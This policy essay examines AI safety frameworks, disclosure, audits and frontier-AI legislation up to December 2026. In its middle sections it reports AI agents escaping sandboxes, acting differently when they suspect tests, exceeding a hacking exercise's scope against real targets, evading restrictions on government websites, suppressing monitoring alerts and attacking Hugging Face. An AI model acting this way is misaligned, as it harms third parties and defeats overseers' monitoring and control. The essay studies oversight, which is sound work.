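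OpenAI's changes are harder to classify. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk, and that its revised framework allowed it to release "high risk" models after taking appropriate precautions. The two rules differ less than these descriptions suggest, because the 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. However, OpenAI also loosened its promise by saying it might release a model with a critical level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

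In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI still promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards during development as well. An internal advisory group reviews the safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, made a weaker promise. If a model neared a dangerous level before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment *or* take other steps, such as more precise testing. By September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) required an internally approved safety case, a written argument that a model's risks are acceptable, before release. It also tightened the rule by extending this review to some large-scale internal uses. The April 2026 version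 raised the standard for protecting models from theft and misuse, but a review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that it still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

### When developers did slow down

In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries tasks and the developer's software rewards success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking as reasons for urgency. The framework requires safeguards during development at that level. The pause is the best available example of a written promise coinciding with real restraint.

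The incident alone might have prompted the response. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after that summer's incidents. Anthropic had removed its general promise to pause six months earlier. The two companies had different written commitments but responded similarly to similar events, which suggests that the events mattered more than the wording, although two companies are too few to establish this.

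OpenAI is also revising the framework that outsiders would use to judge its behaviour. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was preparing another version while the training run was on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* says the new version is meant to include the extra safeguards. That could turn an emergency measure into a standing rule if the final text requires the safeguards rather than just describing them.

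### How openness has changed

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about building, testing and distributing their models. The average score was 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed some questions and added companies, so the fall in the average does not measure how much any one developer's openness declined.

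The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger control of AI, grades safety practices as well as openness. In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. None of the eight companies scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI much more capable than people. Neither scorecard can show that publishing improves conduct. The institute's grades also depend partly on what companies publish, so a developer could raise its grade by publishing more.

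Some developers have released models before publishing their system cards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before its card, and said it had waited because the release was experimental. In August, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its safety commitments. xAI released Grok 4 that summer, about six weeks before its card. Neither company withdrew its model in the meantime. A card published after release comes too late to help the first customers decide whether to use the model, or to let outside critics object before it is released.

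### A large fall in sandbox escapes

The clearest apparent improvement is in tests of whether a model leaves its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach, when it can. Anthropic ran these tests in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also reports the improvement. Both articles relay Anthropic's own results, so neither is independent evidence.

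*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that closely matches this one and is probably the same. The model receives a routine task, and the researchers leave something outside the sandbox that would help to finish it. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models. A reader who sees only the 3.1 percent might conclude that the newer models almost always stay inside. The figure depends heavily on whether it counts looking around outside or using what is found there, so a fair comparison has to keep the definition fixed.

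Instructions also affect how often a model reaches outside its sandbox. O'Rahilly and Kaviani cut that rate by up to 96 percent with simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model or giving it a way to report weaknesses. A cut that large would reduce a rate of 25 percent to 1 percent. These measures could make products safer without changing the model, but two models could not be compared if only one received them.

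It is unclear whether publication caused the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent. O'Rahilly and Kaviani published their account two weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, too late for reactions to it to have affected the model. Publicity about the summer's break-ins came early enough and may have made the problem a higher priority. But Anthropic had other reasons to fix it, since a model that ignores its limits endangers the company's own systems and its customers. Opus 5.5 had scored a similar 3.3 percent, so whatever caused the improvement was not specific to Mythos 5.2. No other developer has published results from the same test, so there is no comparison group.

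### What suspicion does to the figure

Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, Pogorelec reports. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer in tests than in use. Suppose it suspects a test in a share *s* of scenarios. The measured rate is then

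measured rate = *s* × rate when suspicious + (1 − *s*) × rate when unsuspecting

The published misuse rate of 3.1 percent is compatible with very different rates when the model is not suspicious. If the model is suspicious in 90 percent of scenarios and never misuses anything in those, its rate in the rest is 31 percent (0.031 ÷ 0.10). If suspicion makes no difference, that rate is also 3.1 percent.

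The 90 percent figure is invented, but high levels of suspicion are realistic. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. That figure comes from a different test, so it cannot be used directly in the formula.

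Opus 5.5 scored almost the same as Mythos 5.2, though it presumably said less often that it suspected a test. Greater suspicion is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Researchers could also compare the scenarios in which a model voiced suspicion with those in which it did not, but this would miss cases where a model suspected a test without saying so.

Models are less likely to mistake a test for a game when it touches the real world, but such a test can affect people outside it. In a hacking exercise that the UK institute described in August 2026, Mythos 5 went beyond what the exercise allowed in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then its standard practice, and that the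 usual safeguards against hacking were off. The institute has since stopped enabling access as standard. This makes the tests safer, but later models' scores on the same exercise will not be directly comparable with Mythos 5's.

### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed another set of problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

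Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins, but it still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension was a change in conduct, but the company announced it in the same disclosure as the incidents, so readers' reactions cannot have caused it. The expectation of having to explain the incidents in public may have contributed, as may the prospect of more complaints from the agencies, all of which Anthropic notified.

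In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the site marked the tip as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". The police could complain because Anthropic had told them about it, but a police department has no ordinary means of making an AI developer detect such mistakes faster.

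The number of incidents a developer reports is a poor measure of its safety relative to other developers, because a company that searches harder and publishes more will look worse than one that does neither. Similarly, a factory that replaces a low estimate with an accurate measurement appears to pollute more. Anthropic, for example, describes the October report as part of an effort to publish more often about its models' behaviour.

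### What outside reviewers can confirm

In its 186-page Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The next month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the hacking incidents. One limitation listed in the *Risk Report* (2026) is that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

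METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous capabilities in AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. The main reason for reassurance may therefore not last, because developers keep making models more capable. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

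The public can check whether the report's argument makes sense and agrees with earlier ones. METR could also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than someone reading only the public report would conclude.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were judging the company's account of its records. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change during the process.

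In November METR published two assessments, based on much wider access, of how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic this time redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers that the redactions existed and describe them in general terms. The wider access gave METR a better basis for its judgment, but the redactions left everyone else less able to check it.

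The reviewers used their access to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3 times, and rejects the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. In April Anthropic had explained the threshold in terms of doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, and it has since revised it. With an estimate this close to the threshold, the exact definition can determine whether a model is judged to have crossed it.

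Descriptions of safeguards are even harder to check from outside. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security findings, highlights an eleven-month gap in the software that screens for chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic itself missed the fault for most of a year, so outside readers could hardly have found it.

Cotra argues that checking is premature because developers do not yet make structured, standardised claims that someone could verify. They report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. METR has taken a step towards comparison with a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the assessment and mentions every important redaction. Repeating the assessment with the same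 methods would show changes over time better than the companies' separate reports can.

### Whether writing the reports improves practice

A developer may learn something from preparing a report even if nobody reads it, as factory managers did when they first had to add up their toxic releases. The best evidence for this comes from the follow-up to Anthropic's search for break-ins. Its first scan covered about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth in a set the scan had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

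The causal steps are unusually easy to follow here. While preparing records for an outside reviewer, Anthropic found an incident it had overlooked, then searched much more widely. None of this required METR to read the transcripts. The episode is more direct evidence for outside review than for publication, and it shows better detection, which can lead to safer conduct but does not guarantee it.

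Reviewers can also improve the reports. Anthropic wrote its first sabotage risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025 as practice for obligations it expected to have later. The report concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, and Anthropic published an internal and an outside review alongside it. In early 2026 Anthropic gave METR two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR expected the public version to be updated to match the second. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

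The reports also record mistakes that a company might prefer to keep quiet. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's review of the August document, lists a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. It also covers training that graded the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to make its reasoning look acceptable while it continues to behave badly. Writing such mistakes down gives staff an agreed list of things to fix, but it doesn't ensure that they fix them.

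Sometimes a company changes the rule to fit its conduct. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its first framework and found several shortfalls, including a round of tests finished three days late. It responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that this would avoid rushed, poorer-quality work. The change may have been sensible, but it made the commitment less demanding. The roadmap's early successes were modest. By April 2026, about five weeks after publishing it, Anthropic had met two of its goals by launching some ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

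There is evidence that American factories cut toxic releases more when states made them write plans, which gives some reason to expect benefits from writing safety frameworks and system cards. But those state laws applied to careless factories as well as careful ones, whereas the AI developers that volunteer the most detail may already be the most inclined to look for problems. Their experience is therefore a poor guide to what a reluctant developer would do with the same paperwork.

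## From publication duties to audits and halts in AI law

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of "frontier" AI models, meaning the most capable ones, to publish safety frameworks whether or not they want to. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, had first sought a law that could keep a dangerous model off the market.

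### The limit that came first

In August 2024 the California legislature passed Wiener's SB 1047. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to adopt a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Before release, it would have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place. The bill would have barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. From 2026 it would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, according to a digest by LegiPlex, a legislation tracker.

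The ban on release was a substantive constraint, but it was vague because a court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening against the bill, as Pho (2026) recounts in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do. He also objected that the bill singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The veto led to an expert working group, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and the group's 2025 report recommended an approach called "trust, but verify". In July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53, which had been a narrower bill. *Senator Wiener Expands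 AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes the expanded version as the first transparency requirement of its kind in the country. Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

Disclosure was therefore partly a fallback in California, as it was for CDP's founders. But the proposed limit on AI models came much closer to becoming law, since both houses passed SB 1047 before the governor vetoed it. That bill may even have helped SB 53, because companies that had fought a release ban could accept a reporting law as the milder option. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only qualified support, endorsed SB 53.

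### What SB 53 made compulsory

The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on the model's risks and how they assessed them. Several developers already did both voluntarily, but could have stopped at any time.

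*SB 53* also requires developers to disclose some information to the government instead of the public. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger. The law exempts these documents from California's public-records act, so the public cannot obtain them. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

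According to the committee's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards. A developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This is a planning duty, like those some states imposed on factories using toxic chemicals.

SB 53's biggest change is the duty to follow the framework. Before 2026, nobody outside a company could enforce the promises in its framework. Now the attorney general can, but only while a promise remains in the framework. A developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, and the law did not prevent it from doing so.

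### The hack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). This was the first widely known case of AI systems attacking another company. Pho reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

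The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps to explain this. It covers four kinds of event:

| Event | What the law also requires |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Actual harm from a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion |
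| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | A materially higher catastrophic risk, and no test designed to provoke the deception |

OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt. The deception category doesn't require an injury, but whether it applied would depend on what the agents did to OpenAI's monitoring and on how one classifies a hacking test that got out of control.

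SB 1047 would probably have covered the attack. It would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. That definition includes near misses, whereas most of SB 53's applies only after someone is hurt. According to Pho, Wiener now thinks settling for the narrower law was a mistake.

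The gap made little difference to what the public knew about this attack, since OpenAI announced it anyway. It may have mattered more for incidents with no victim who could publicize them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Voluntary disclosure revealed about a third of the incidents, if those figures are right. If SB 53 had covered the rest, the state would have known about them but the public would not, because incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential.

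### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. They disagreed about whether the framework required those safeguards for every model rated "High" for hacking, or only for models that could also work independently for long periods. A company that writes its own safety framework can leave a requirement ambiguous and then choose the less demanding reading.

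The state's main case so far relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. He asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, to make it surrender any profits from them, and to impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each entity, the penalties would total only $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). Courts can count violations in other ways, but the order to change would probably matter much more to OpenAI than the fines.

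Disclosure did contribute to this case. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contrasts OpenAI's public assurances that it strictly controlled its experiments with signs that agents were escaping, which it alleges the company ignored or missed. Without such assurances, it would be harder to accuse a company of misleading anyone. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta also cites OpenAI's own reports, including one that its internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts.

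The same mechanism could make developers more guarded. OpenAI told Boone that the suit singled it out over a problem every major developer had identified, and pointed to the detailed reports it had published since the attack. If prosecutors quote the most candid reports in court, other companies' lawyers have a reason to make theirs less detailed. A legal duty to report reduces this problem because companies then also take a risk by staying silent, but only for the incidents it covers.

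Bonta said in December that the attorney general's office was monitoring compliance with SB 53, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Like California, New York backed away from a limit. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators had agreed to replace much of the text, including the ban, with wording close to SB 53. From January 2027, large developers must publish a framework, as in California, but must report safety incidents to New York within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers.

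Illinois's SB 315, of July 2026, adds a requirement for annual outside audits from 2028. Developers that have let METR or other reviewers examine their reports chose the reviewer and the timing, but under the Illinois law they will not be able to skip a year.

The EU combined disclosure with other duties from the start. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025, developers of new models in this category have had to notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce any systemic risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which involves writing a safety framework and sending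 the Commission a report on each model.

The duty to reduce risks goes beyond SB 53, though the act sets no numerical limit on them, and the Commission has stronger powers to enforce it. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU enacted the power to take models off the market before any American state required developers to publish a framework, much as it capped industrial emissions before Britain passed its company reporting law.

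### Auditing a promise and setting a limit

An audit can check whether a developer did what it promised, or whether its model is safe enough by someone else's standard. Take an invented test that measures how often a model completes a cyberattack. The developer's framework says it will not release a model that succeeds more often than a ceiling it has chosen. It later raises the ceiling. A state limit, by contrast, stays at 10 percent:

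| | Company's ceiling | Model's success rate | Audit against the framework | State limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 15% | Pass | Fail |
| Next model, after the company raises its ceiling | 40% | 35% | Pass | Fail |

The second model is more than twice as good at attacks, yet an honest auditor would find that both comply with the framework. An audit cannot make the ceiling stricter, but it can reveal that a developer never ran the test or misreported the result, and it can make an unannounced change to the ceiling easier to notice.

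California took a step towards outside standards in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405. The laws create a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), describes the July version of the bill, in which a new seven-member commission, with two seats for businesses that develop or use AI, would write two kinds of standard. The minimum standard would test whether a system complied with state law, and the advanced standard would test whether it substantially exceeded the law's requirements.

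For a frontier developer, the minimum standard refers back to SB 53, and so largely to the developer's own framework. The advanced standard could cover whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is much closer to a limit, but nobody has to meet it. The July version of SB 813 created no liability merely for failing a standard and did not itself require any developer to hire an auditor. That version mainly regulated the auditors and placed no new duties on a developer that wanted no audit, although CBS News headlined its report *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

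Technology trade associations still opposed SB 813, while AI safety groups supported it. Both sides may have been thinking about future laws, since legislators can more easily require audits once standards and registered auditors exist. Reporting similarly helped New York City cap emissions from buildings.

### The bills of December 2026

California legislators proposed limits as soon as their next session opened on 7 December 2026. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems.

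California's proposed Assure Act would place independent auditors inside AI companies and let state officials halt a model's training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. It would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to model development, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). An on-site auditor could see problems as they arise, while a yearly reviewer depends on the company's records. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so a rule that applied only at release would not have stopped them. A power to halt training could have stopped them if officials had known about the earlier warning signs.

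A second bill, Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, combines reporting with limits. It would make leading developers publish monthly figures on how much computing power they use for safety and how much for making models more capable. Independent evaluators would check the figures. The bill would also cap the share of computing power that companies could use for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, and would make companies wait before using a new model to help train others. Becker said it would apply to the five developers moving fastest.

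Reports on the bill differ over when the limits would apply. One Focal article describes a cap that the Office of Emergency Services would review every quarter. Another, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), says the office could set limits only after certain findings, for example that progress was threatening developers' ability to control their systems. Under the second version, monthly reports might be a developer's only obligation for years.

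The monthly figures would measure the same thing that the cap restricts, as the EU's ship reports did when the EU began charging for carbon dioxide. But a cap on a *share*, like a carbon-intensity target, lets the total grow. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of computing power and may use 20 percent of it, or 200 units, for self-improvement. If it doubles its computing power, it may use 400 units, and self-improvement can speed up without any breach. The office could correct for this at the quarterly reviews by lowering the percentage as companies grew.

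These are all proposals, and legislators may weaken or reject them. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign whatever passes.

### Federal bills and preemption

Federal preemption could still override the state laws. A US budget bill would have banned enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. Its supporters tried again that autumn through the yearly defence bill, over the objections of 36 state attorneys general, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

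President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other agencies to look for ways around them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can make defending one expensive. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, had also suggested that it might override state AI laws with its own rules. Bonta and other attorneys general also objected to that, in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

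The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill from June 2026, would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, but it would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Such a freeze is one of the clearest signs of displacement. SB 53 does something similar on a smaller scale by barring California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

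By December the terms had changed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three federal bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

| Bill | Who would test models | How far the limits go |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards that models must meet, and possible bounds on how fast capabilities grow |
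| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release of an advanced model without government approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Power to block a model, but no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, was the only one of the three with support from both parties, though only one Republican backed it. Most of it would take effect 18 months after passage, but the government could issue emergency halts almost immediately.

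Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, and no federal statute overrode the state laws on frontier models. But a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. They describe the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme as, in effect, a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach. If so, developers already face some federal control over releases, but it depends on administration policy, which a later president could abandon.

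### The argument over starting with transparency

*Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, makes the fullest case for SB 53's approach. They argue that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in the wrong remedies, but waiting leaves people exposed. A transparency law helps by producing evidence about risks that later laws can use. Companies hold most of the expertise, so they design the safeguards, and the government checks their claims. Ziosi and colleagues write that the law should not be "the final chapter", and they want California to make sure it learns enough about serious incidents.

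The Hugging Face attack is a difficult case for this argument, because the law produced no report on the sort of event that later legislators would want to know about. This gap may be a drafting error rather than a flaw in the whole approach. A lower reporting threshold would fix it without limiting what anyone may build. The report's contributors also have ties to the policy they assess. One, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group that proposed it and has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the state office that receives the incident reports.

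In 2024 Anthropic argued for outside testing but thought that nobody yet knew what standards to test against, according to the committee's SB 813 analysis. By June 2026, Amodei was calling for binding rules, including compulsory outside tests for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic's accompanying framework would give evaluators unredacted risk reports and let them publish their disagreements and say whether the company's redactions were justified.

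In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei went further and called for evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause, but Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want one and do not see more reporting as a substitute. According to a November article in the libertarian magazine Reason, their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent systems and systems with listed "precursor" traits.

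David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that large companies ask for rules because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals cannot. The current state laws give it limited support. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue, and Becker's bill would cover only five developers, so a start-up would escape most of the burden. Capture could instead happen through the people who write the standards. Two of the seven seats on California's commission go to businesses that develop or use AI, and a standard that matched the largest developers' existing practices would cost them little.

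### What pushed the laws forward

Within fifteen months of SB 53's signing, legislators had moved from requiring publication to introducing bills that would halt training. To credit disclosure with this shift, one would need to show that it removed the obstacle that existed in 2024, which was doubt about whether the dangers were real enough to justify limits. By December 2026 most of that doubt was gone in Sacramento, but SB 53's reports can have done little to remove it. The incident reports are confidential, and the legislators who introduced the December bills had not seen the first anonymised summary, which the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish until 2027.

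The case that incidents drive AI law is stronger than the case that disclosure does. Fifteen states responded to the Hugging Face attack by jointly demanding transparency and accountability, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's statement *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California legislators questioned AI executives at a hearing in October, as Leathley (2026) reports in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*. Bonta backs Becker's bill as a way to address the problems behind the state's lawsuit against OpenAI.

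But the attack cannot explain the move towards audits, which had started earlier. The California Senate passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 before the attack, and the Great American AI Act and Amodei's call for blocking powers both date from June. Rising capabilities explain the move better, and Amodei gave them as his reason, writing that risks he had once considered abstract were "clearly here". In April, Anthropic had restricted access to a new model because of its hacking ability. The attack seems to have mattered more for later proposals, which moved from outside audits and control over releases to powers over training.

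The November elections probably helped in Washington. Democrats will control Congress from January, and the three federal bills followed or gained strength soon after the vote. The elections cannot explain much in California, where Democrats controlled the legislature both when it passed SB 1047 and when it settled for SB 53. The summer's incidents may also have contributed to voters' worries, so the elections and the incidents are not fully separate causes.

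Voluntary disclosure did play a part. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed after OpenAI's announcement made it harder to dismiss the attack as one company's mistake. But OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, according to the complaint, and Hugging Face published its own account. The public would probably have heard about it even if OpenAI had said nothing. But nobody else could have reported most of what the later admissions revealed, and Bonta's lawsuit relies heavily on them. SB 53 did not require the company to disclose the figure of more than 80 incidents, which investigators obtained by questioning it.

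SB 53 did not prevent stronger proposals, at least in its first year, but it doesn't deserve much credit for them yet either. Its clearest contribution was to establish which companies the state regulates, require each of them to write a framework that an auditor can test, and put one state office in charge of incident reports. Becker's bill would give that office the power to set limits.
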